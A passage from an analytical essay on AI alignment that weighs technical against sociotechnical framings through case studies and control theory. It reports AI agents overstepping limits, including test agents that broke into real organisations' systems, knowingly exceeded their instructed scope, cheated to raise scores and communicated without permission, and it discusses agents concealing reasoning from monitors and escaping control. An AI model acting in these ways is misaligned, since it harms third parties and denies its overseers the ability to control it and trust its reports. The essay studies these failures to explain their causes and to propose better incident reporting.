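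One proposal is to align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in it should negotiate. A court interpreter, for example, should translate an insult accurately even if both sides would prefer a softer version. This would change what engineers train towards, but professions and the people they serve could still write the standards while engineers train models to meet them, provided that a training method exists that can handle such standards.

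AI systems may also change the values they are supposed to follow, which Großmann calls performative target shift. For instance, if millions of people get used to agents that act without asking, they may come to expect less control than they now want. Somebody would then have to decide whether to aim at the views people held before or the views the system helped to produce, and a target chosen once, before training, doesn't settle this.

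### When one kind of alignment sets back another

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* describes three ideals: AI should perform tasks reliably, it should not create or worsen bad social trends, and it should not try to take over. The paper argues that work on one ideal can harm another. For example, people worried about misinformation want models that make up fewer facts, but people worried about takeover may object that a better-informed model is also better at deceiving its overseers, unless developers add specific countermeasures. Similarly, training a model so that its visible reasoning never looks objectionable may please users but teach the model to hide its intentions.

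These arguments are about what could happen, and the paper leaves measuring how often it does to later research. It gives one observed example of progress in one respect and regress in another: in tests after their release, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models made up facts more often than GPT-4.5. The paper also accepts that some work, such as removing dangerous material from training data, serves several ideals at once.

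*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measured such conflicts directly on a smaller scale. In one set of training runs, answers became more helpful at every setting but less concise at some. Disagreement between the two kinds of rating was not enough to predict a trade-off, because the overall correlation between them also mattered.

All this is a strong reason not to treat "more aligned" as a single scale on which engineers can make neutral progress. But even when two targets conflict, engineers may still be able to train a model towards whichever one people choose.

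### Changing the principles and keeping the method

Constitutional AI is the best evidence that the two can be separated, because it trains a model to follow a written document that somebody else can replace. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then turned the proposals with broad support into a public constitution. Anthropic used the same method to train one model on this constitution and another on a constitution written by its own staff.

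The two documents shared roughly half of their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on language and math tests, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it was also more likely to reframe a question positively where the other model refused to answer.

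A group of outsiders supplied the principles, the engineers kept their method, and the model kept its general abilities. This directly supports a modest version of the simple thesis. But both constitutions came from the same country and overlapped considerably, so the experiment tested only a small change of values. The two models may also have been similar because the constitutions mostly agreed, or because the parts of the training the models shared had more influence than either document.

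The public did not make every value judgement either. The organisers merged duplicate proposals, left out those that divided participants into opposing camps, and reworded the rest as instructions that the training method could use. General principles also leave many small decisions to engineers. Großmann cites a well-known project to remove gender stereotypes from a language system, in which the researchers cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Almost everyone would agree with both decisions, but a vote on a principle such as "avoid stereotypes" would not have settled them.

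In STELA, a 2024 project, Bergman and colleagues gathered public input through discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Each group looked at examples of a language model's answers and worked out together what was wrong with them. Discussing particular answers brought out norms that participants might not have thought to propose in the abstract. STELA is evidence about how to find out what people want, but because the researchers did not train a model on the results, it leaves open whether a training method can deliver what they want.

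Developers still treat public input on their models' values as advice. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it had surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and had changed some of its written rules in response, but OpenAI decided which changes to make. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in 2026, without a public vote. The methods for changing a model's principles have thus advanced further than the political process for choosing them, and the same company usually still chooses the principles and trains the model to follow them.

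### Fair processes

Gabriel did not expect people to agree on the true morality, and thought that imposing it on those who disagreed would be a form of domination even if somebody found it. He looked for a fair way to choose principles instead, and considered three:

- *Overlapping consensus.* People who disagree about morality in general may still endorse some of the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are the leading example. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave most questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance and have less support.
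- *The veil of ignorance.* People imagine choosing principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Gabriel thinks they would want safe AI and some human control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most.
- *Social choice.* People vote or deliberate, which can give the result legitimacy as well as a justification.

In the 2025 paper *A matter of principle?*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling went further and argued that AI should be aligned with principles chosen through a fair process. They say that "do what the user intends" and "be helpful, honest and harmless" are both incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance when an AI system affects several people and neither can be justified to all of them. They think principles chosen through a fair process could be justified to everyone affected, even people who would have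 preferred different ones.

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. With the 100 raters, for example, a majority vote and a Borda count are both reasonable and treat every rater equally, but they choose different answers. The raters could vote on which procedure to use, but they would first need a procedure for that vote. Gabriel had already mentioned the danger of such a regress.

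The objection is correct, but moving a dispute from outcomes to procedures is still useful whenever the procedures are less contested. People who disagree bitterly about a policy often agree on how to decide it, and the losers of an election usually accept the result even if they think the voting system is flawed. Such agreement is more likely within one country than across the world, where no common procedure has much authority. Gabriel noted that companies had written the largest share of the 84 AI ethics codes in one review, and that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in the debate.

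A fair process also needs engineers to put its result into practice faithfully. If a citizens' assembly deliberates and a developer then trains a reward model on the members' pooled comparisons, the training combines their preferences by Borda count, even if the assembly never chose that rule. The assembly would also have to decide how to combine its members' ratings, and someone who understands reward models would have to explain to them that they have this choice.

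### A test of the simple thesis

Researchers could test the simple thesis by repeating Anthropic's comparison using constitutions that differ much more. One might tell a model to maximise total benefit, another to respect certain rights whatever the consequences, a third to favour the worst-off, and a fourth to follow the standards of a profession. The same team would train a model on each, with the same method and equal effort. Supporters of each constitution would then judge how well the models' answers followed their principles in situations the training had not covered, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

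If all four models followed their principles about equally well, the simple thesis would be true enough in practice, and defenders of a narrow problem could say that they leave the choice of values open. If the model trained on rights kept trading them away despite more training, Gabriel's worry would be justified for that method, and the researchers would need to try others. A method that handled rights well but did worse on total benefit would be the strongest evidence against separation, because choosing a method would then mean choosing between moral theories.

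A similar test would measure how much the hidden voting rule matters. Researchers could train three models on the same ratings from people who disagree, combining the ratings by the Borda count for one model, majority rule for another, and the cautious method for the third. If the models gave real users much the same answers, developers could reasonably treat the rule as a technical detail. If the answers differed on subjects such as medical advice or benefit claims, developers would have good reason to ask the people affected which rule to use.

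## What caused the failures of deployed AI systems?

Sociotechnical critics cite real cases of good models failing in badly prepared settings, while researchers on intent alignment cite real cases of agents knowingly breaking rules. To judge what a case supports, it helps to ask whether the same model would have been harmless in another setting, and whether a better-aligned model, one that more reliably did what its operator intended, would have avoided the harm in this one.

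A failure can be caused by both the model and its setting, because many harms happen only when both have a weakness. Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times in a test that should be sealed off from the internet. By mistake, 100 of the runs have an open connection, and the agent misuses it in 10 of them. Closing the connection would have prevented all 10 harmful runs, and so would training the agent never to misuse a connection. The setting and the model therefore each caused all of the harm, and their shares add up to 200%.

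This weakens arguments from single cases. If a better setting would have prevented a failure, work on models may still be necessary, and vice versa. Choosing between the remedies also requires knowing what resources each would have taken, who could have applied it, and what else it would prevent. Closing the connection makes one test safe for any agent, while a more trustworthy agent is safer wherever people use it, provided that its training also works outside the test.

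The answers are also guesses about what would have happened if the model or the setting had been different. They are most reliable when somebody changed one of the two and kept everything else the same.

### Clinics, hospitals and a chatbot's instructions

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. In laboratory tests, a Google model detected the disease about as well as specialists did, and it could answer within minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the model in 11 clinics and interviewed them.

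In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Its designers had made it reject unclear photographs to avoid mistakes, but some clinics had no room they could darken, so their photographs were often unclear. A patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist somewhere else, which could mean missing a day of work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in an image the system had rejected. Slow internet connections also delayed patients in the queue.

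The same model would have rejected fewer images in a dark room with a fast connection, so the answer to the question about settings is almost certainly yes. Google's team improved the process without changing the model by having a specialist review rejected images before sending patients on a journey. The question about a better-aligned model is harder to apply. A model that could read dim photographs would be more capable, but no better aligned on Christiano's definition. The only choice that concerned alignment was how unclear an image had to be before the system rejected it. A stricter threshold means fewer missed cases but more wasted journeys, and the nurses knew better than the developers how much a journey burdened patients.

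The study was observational, and nobody compared the same clinic with and without better lighting. A later trial at nine Thai sites supports its explanation. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reported that the system caught 91% of patients whose eye disease threatened their sight, compared with 85% for specialists, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. In 2024 Google licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India, with a goal of six million screenings over ten years.

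Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, offered them a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They measured the chance that a patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. They found a value of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

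Epic's sepsis model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays at a threshold within the company's recommended range, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so most of its correct alerts gave doctors little information they weren't already acting on.

Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model to their own patients before using it, which the Michigan researchers had not done. A study of 24 US hospitals gives other evidence that the setting mattered. When Covid-19 changed the mix of patients, the unchanged model's daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

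Later research put much of the blame back on the model. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model's scores were most accurate once doctors had already begun to suspect sepsis. On predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture, which doctors request when they suspect a serious infection, the model did about as well as a coin toss. It had learned partly from what doctors do when they are worried, so its scores often reflected suspicions they already had. A model with this fault would give poor early warning however well a hospital tuned its alerts.

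The sepsis case is weaker evidence for the sociotechnical framing than it looks, because hospitals wanted early warning and the model was trained to do something else. In 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Since Epic changed both the model and the way hospitals fit it to their setting, it is hard to tell how much either change helped.

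The setting can also be a few lines of instructions. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in replies to users of the social network X. Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the chatbot, "independent of the underlying language model". For 16 hours, the update had given Grok old instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Grok's replies to extremist posts tended to be extremist too.

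On this account, the same model without these instructions would have behaved acceptably. But the day after the outburst, Musk had given a different explanation, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which is a weakness in the model. A model that more firmly refused to praise Hitler could have received the same instructions and done much less harm. Both explanations may be correct. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions and seeing what changed. This is the right kind of experiment, but xAI's statement gave no results and did not report trying the same lines on any other model.

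The episode also had an organisational cause. In May 2025, somebody at xAI had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and the chatbot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised to review such changes more strictly, but two months later another change to the instructions went wrong. Soon afterwards, xAI found that its next model, Grok 4, sometimes searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up jokes about the July episode.

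### A wrong target and a wrong training signal

The health risk scores that Kroll and colleagues criticise used the cost of care as a measure of illness, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Patients above a certain score automatically qualified for an extra care programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8.

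The model was good at the task its developers had set, predicting costs about equally well for both groups. More data or a more faithful training method would have improved its cost predictions but left the bias in place.

Obermeyer and colleagues then changed the target by training new models on the same data to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group rose from 14% to 27%. Working with the manufacturer, they also tried a target that combined cost with health, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. This is the strongest causal evidence in any of these cases because the researchers changed only the target and published the result.

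Even in this case, the original scores would have been suitable in another setting, such as an insurer planning next year's budget. The target, cost, was wrong only for choosing who needed care, and somebody had to decide to use it for that purpose. The case supports the technical framing in one respect, since a change inside the model removed most of the bias. It also supports the sociotechnical critics, because the developers could not have learned from the model's test results on cost that the change was needed.

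In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the model began to flatter users. It praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) identifies a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as a likely cause. The new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

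Within a few days, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and then restored the previous version of the model. The app and its users stayed the same, so this is fairly good evidence that both the instructions and the training mattered. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change helped.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to hold back a release.

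Whether better alignment would have prevented the harm depends on which of Gabriel's six targets is meant. The users' ratings reflected what they sincerely liked. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers. A model that flatters people who enjoy flattery is well aligned with their expressed preferences but badly aligned with their interests.

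### Tests that reached real organisations

The most disputed cases come from 2026 and happened during testing, before any customer was involved. In July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing a standard exercise that required them to find hidden information on a simulated network. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

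The same models would not have reached real organisations, or done this harm, if the connection had been closed. Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. It leaves these safeguards off in such tests to measure what a model can do.

Whether a better-aligned model would have avoided the harm depends on what each model believed. Under Christiano's definition, an assistant that acts on a false belief has made a mistake but is still aligned, and these models had been told something false. However, they did not all remain ignorant:

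- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and it did not stop in any of them. In two of the runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then talked itself back into believing in the simulation and published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.
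- An unreleased research model worked out late in its run that its target was real, and stopped.

False information explains much of this but does not excuse the runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on. A model that stopped as soon as it had good reason to think its target was real would have done less damage, though even the research model went further than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, so the research model may have stopped because it was better trained or because it saw clearer evidence.

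In July, Anthropic provisionally judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic has since carried out an alignment assessment covering four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, and has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives a simpler account, attributing the breaches to misconfigured test environments. Anyone who counted causes in that monitor would attribute the case to the test environment and would not learn that one model continued after recognising that its target was real.

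OpenAI's incident is harder to explain by a false belief. In July 2026, many of its agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to four patterns of misalignment: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

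The best evidence about what the agents understood comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They read agents' recorded reasoning and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' instructions clearly limited them to one specified method on one target, and many agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One of them wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and continued.

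Großmann cites this report for calling the event a "misalignment incident". The label is justified even by Großmann's strict standard that people must fix the intention before they look at the outcome, because OpenAI had stated the limits in advance and the agents recognised that they were crossing them. The agents were also misaligned by Christiano's definition, because they were not trying to do what their operator wanted.

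The cause of the behaviour cannot be inferred from the label. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because these questions were outside the agreed scope. However, OpenAI asked them to consider whether the test itself had contributed, and they found that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

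The agents had also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Most already had the correct answers, but they believed a grader would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, and the agents gained nothing from the attack. A clear statement of the scoring rules might have removed much of their motive, though not their willingness to cheat.

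After the incident, OpenAI also measured the effect of the setting directly, by comparing how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that the setting mattered, but the measurement is OpenAI's own, a drop that large is probably the best case, and OpenAI did not publish the rates.

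Even a rate of 0.1% might not be low enough, because these agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack began to spread, over 90% quickly joined. When OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents at once, dozens would still misbehave at that rate, and one could be enough to draw in others.

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw the others' activity on the board and judged it clearly unethical. A better-aligned model that refused every time would also have prevented most of the harm in the same setting. Such refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues found that agents sometimes expressed ethical doubts, but that these very rarely changed what the agents did.

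OpenAI's account of the training makes the two questions harder to separate. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. The model's habits in July were therefore partly a product of the environments in which OpenAI had trained it earlier. Similarly, GPT-4o's flattery came from users' reactions.

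OpenAI's staff also missed chances to intervene. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant the agent's use of the board was. An STPA is designed to find this kind of gap. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the recorded reasoning of models in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was running by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

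### Causes and confidence

The table lists the most likely causes and how well the evidence supports each one. "Better-aligned" means more reliably doing what the operator intended, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Case | Likely causes | Harmless in another setting? | Avoided by a better-aligned model? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy screening in Thailand | Dim rooms, slow connections, journeys after each rejected image | Yes | Mostly doesn't apply; a more capable model would have helped | Fairly high: field observation, and a later trial found the model accurate |
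| Epic's sepsis model | Training data that reflected doctors' suspicions; different patients | Partly | Yes, if trained to give early warning | High that it performed badly, low on how to divide the blame |
| Grok, July 2025 | Changed instructions, a compliant model, weak control over changes | Probably | Probably | Low: xAI's account, without published results |
| Health risk scores | Cost used as a measure of illness | Yes, for budgeting | Yes, with illness as the target | High: researchers changed the target and the bias fell |
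| GPT-4o, April 2025 | User ratings in the training reward; no test for flattery | Partly: new instructions helped | Yes, if aligned with users' interests | Fairly high: OpenAI restored the old model, but gave no figures |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | An open connection and false instructions; one model carried on regardless | Yes | In some runs | High on the connection, low on the models' share |
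| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Habits from training, impossible tasks, missing safeguards | Mostly | Yes | High that the agents broke known limits, moderate on why |

No row supports a purely model-level or purely contextual explanation of all the harm. The cases in which somebody changed the target or the setting and measured the effect are also the ones that say most about cause. Incident reports would settle more disputes if they recorded the following:

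- *The limits set in advance.* Reports should give the agent's instructions and permissions as they stood before anything went wrong. Without them, nobody can tell whether the agent broke a limit or the operator never set one.
- *What the model had reason to believe, and when.* This information separates an Anthropic model that thought it was in a simulation from an OpenAI agent that knew it was out of bounds. Recorded reasoning is useful evidence, but a model could learn to hide its intentions from it.
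- *Runs without harm.* Anthropic reported how many runs it had searched, but not how many had an open connection that the model left alone. If there were ten such runs, then six breaches are alarming, and if there were 50,000, the models usually behaved well.
- *What changed in training.* The Decoder's account of METR's recommendations gives this a central place. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and to investigate in the most serious cases what motives drove the behaviour, and how those motives arose from training and deployment.
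- *Who knew, and who could have stopped it.* The tester who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off and the team that saw the message board in May both had useful information. A report on the model alone would leave them out.
- *Who investigated, and on what terms.* Wijk and colleagues disclose that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and that they were conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They stand by their conclusions. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents running on the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers.

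The most useful addition would be a set of replays in which investigators run the original model and a retrained one, each in the original setting and in an improved one. Suppose they run each combination 1,000 times. If the original model causes harm 100 times in the original setting and once in the improved setting, and the retrained model causes harm five times in the original setting, then either remedy alone would prevent almost all of the harm, and the developer could choose by cost or apply both. If the retrained model still causes harm 80 times in the original setting, the developer would do much better to fix the setting first.

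Outside investigators could run replays privately, so companies need not publish any that would teach people how to attack a system, but they do need to keep the model available. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restricted access to the main model involved and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use it either. Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents had done but could not run the model under different conditions to see whether it would have done the same.

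## Would sociotechnical methods hold for AI agents more capable than people?

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents had written out their reasoning where people could read it. A more capable agent that wanted to get past its overseers might leave no such record. The most serious objection to the sociotechnical framing rests on this possibility. Engineers learned to control complicated systems in mines, airlines and power plants, where no part of the system both understood the whole better than its managers and planned against them.

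### A part that plans

Suppose hospital staff check a random 2% of the records an AI agent writes. If a software fault corrupts 100 records, the staff have about an 87% chance of finding at least one, and can then trace the fault. If the agent deliberately falsifies one record, they have a 2% chance of finding it, or no chance if the agent can work out which records they will check.

Institutions already deal with people who plan against them. Banks catch dishonest clerks by splitting a transaction among several employees, rotating their duties and auditing the accounts. These measures work because the auditors are about as clever as the clerks, and because a clerk who wants to steal a great deal usually needs accomplices, any of whom might confess. A thousand copies of one AI model could share an aim, work without rest and know every published auditing technique. A copy used as the auditor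 might share that aim too. In that case Yudkowsky would be right that the interface between developers and a powerful AI differs in kind from the interfaces inside a company.

### The four conditions for control

According to Leveson, a controller needs a goal, a model of the process it controls, and ways to observe and affect that process. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how an advanced AI could cause control to fail. It considers a simple arrangement in which a person, such as an employee of an AI company, sends commands to a system that contains an AI and gets information back.

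The controllers of a capable agent still have a *goal*, but they may become reluctant to act on it. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the people in charge know they should take an AI system offline but don't, because the company earns money from it, a public service depends on it, or they have staked their reputations on it. In another, a government relaxes its rules after a period without accidents, which may have been due only to luck. Neither scenario requires a superhuman agent. An agent very good at persuasion could also change what its controllers wanted, as Wei Dai feared.

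The *power to act* is more vulnerable. An agent with aims of its own might carry out only the commands that suit it, or evade a command by claiming that the real operator was an impostor. It could also act much faster than people. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other researchers, David Krueger (2023) contrasted the milliseconds in which an AI could act with the weeks that an organisation takes to discuss its results. He expected this difference to make human approval extremely expensive. But an operator can still cut off a more intelligent agent's electricity, provided that the agent runs only on machines the operator controls.

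The controller's *model* of a more capable agent can't predict exactly what the agent will do, because anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who think an agent has learned the goal they trained it for, when it has learned another that looks the same in tests, and controllers who underestimate an agent that hid its abilities. A cruder model can sometimes be enough. For example, a bank that caps every transfer at $10,000 doesn't have to predict how a clerk might steal. But the cap protects the bank only if its staff know every way money can leave, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one they missed.

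*Observation* is the condition most at risk, because the agent may produce much of the information that its overseers see. Unlike a stuck valve, an agent could also tamper with the instruments used to monitor it. Großmann cites research showing that monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it, and that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning encouraged concealment. When observation fails, the controllers may not learn that the other conditions have failed too.

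### What an STPA can settle about loss of control

Barrett and colleagues turned their scenarios into a checklist of AI-related causes for engineers carrying out an STPA. They tried it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found the checklist straightforward to apply and many of its entries relevant. But they wrote both the checklist and the example, and did not compare their framework with others.

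The study leaves out several agents acting together, so it doesn't cover the thousand copies in the bank. It also doesn't address AI that improves itself, regulators above the controller, people who sabotage controls, or how to align a model. The researchers call it an open question whether their framework applies to AGI or superintelligence.

One reply to the objection is that engineers have already applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of people who together can do far more than the executive could alone. Barrett and colleagues accept that an AI may differ from such an organisation in its speed, in how hard it pursues an objective and in how widely it can deceive. The comparison also depends on employees having different interests, so that some would report a plot by the others.

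Their better reply is that if no control structure could contain a proposed system, the analysis may help its designers see that they should not build it. This does not require anyone to outwit the agent, but the designers must recognise the problem in advance and give up a valuable product. The disasters that Kroll and colleagues reviewed give little reason to expect that they would.

Organisational structure can also make up for unreliable parts. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a team of AI agents in which software gives the agents that check a document different information from the agent that wrote it, and no agent can override this. One checking agent classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated, which led to further revision. This is evidence that separating duties catches careless agents, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a writer that is more capable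 than its checker and tries to deceive it.

### Does capability bring power?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the objection's assumption that a more capable AI system will be more powerful, meaning better able to change the world around it. A chess program, for example, can play better than any person and still only suggest moves. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and criticises the habit of treating it as a separate species. They think that institutions, incentives and regulation largely determine how much power a model gets. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish considers the link between capability and power the heart of their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence.

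The events of 2026 weaken this argument when the capability is hacking. OpenAI withheld internet access from its agents, but they obtained it anyway. Capability and power stay separate only while the agent can't break the barriers between them. The breaches in Anthropic's tests are weaker evidence of this, because someone had left the connection open by mistake.

Narayanan also expects AI to transform the world over decades, not months or years, because there are so many bottlenecks between capability and impact, as he told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. This is plausible for hospitals and housing associations, which have to retrain staff and change procedures. His argument is less reassuring about loss of control, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customer had to adopt anything.

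Narayanan and Kapoor applied their view to these incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026). They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and think known control methods would have prevented the attack. But they write that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. They expect control to keep pace only if companies invest in new research, turn existing techniques into usable tools, and change their organisations so that people use those tools.

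This claim, that more capable agents need not become uncontrollable, depends on people investing enough in controlling them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that needs no technical breakthroughs to control, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this by calling for new research. The incidents don't settle what would happen with agents far more capable than their overseers, because the agents at OpenAI were trying to do well on a test, they left readable records, and OpenAI could still restrict access to the main model afterwards.

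### If every agent did as it was told

Krueger argues that solving the narrow problem, so that every AI agent did what its principal wanted, would not be enough. If everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, he suggests, existing laws and norms probably couldn't cope, because many people would start to exploit flaws that nobody exploits now. Aligning AI with its users would be like this, and he thinks it might look a little like anarchy, though norms might adapt if the change came smoothly enough. Aligning AI with its developers would be like only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, waking up a million times smarter, which would concentrate power to an extreme degree.

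Krueger also argues that partial success at alignment can be dangerous. Companies have little reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and companies are then strongly tempted to release it. He calls this stage the "ditch of danger". He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and says that if such systems exist, we will probably all die very quickly. That conclusion depends on how many are released. If the risks are independent, a thousand releases would carry a combined risk of about 0.1%, and a million would carry about 63%.

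In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Krueger and four co-authors argue that humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and participation. If AI systems can supply these things more cheaply, institutions have less reason to keep people content, and votes and purchases become weaker ways of correcting them.

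The hospital's managers, for example, need doctors to approve discharges, and a doctor who thinks the target is cruel can refuse. If obedient AI agents did the doctors' work, nobody on the wards could obstruct the managers, and the families would lose a protection that nobody had designed. Such losses can reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs many workers could spend the savings on lobbying for laws that suit it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, credits these scenarios with examining social, economic, political, military and legal risks together.

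The argument for gradual disempowerment is strongest if AI becomes a competitive substitute for people in most roles, which Narayanan would expect to take a long time. A defender of the technical framing could reply that well-aligned agents would warn their principals and help them agree on limits. But each company would still gain by replacing more of its staff than its rivals, so a warning alone might change little. Much of the evidence for or against this scenario does not yet exist.

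### Experiments on teams of agents

Researchers can already test a smaller version of the claim, namely that a group of well-trained agents may behave worse than one of them alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as business consultants in scenarios based on US enforcement actions, such as one in which the lender Countrywide Financial paid a large settlement over discriminatory loans. In two software tasks, they had to recommend news articles or decide which patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

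The researchers used a language model to score the consultants' proposals from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from Claude's constitution. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher than teams, while teams did better on business goals. Single agents refused more often, but the difference was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals from 0 to 1 without knowing which came from teams. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38.

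Shen and colleagues traced the difference to two features of the teams:

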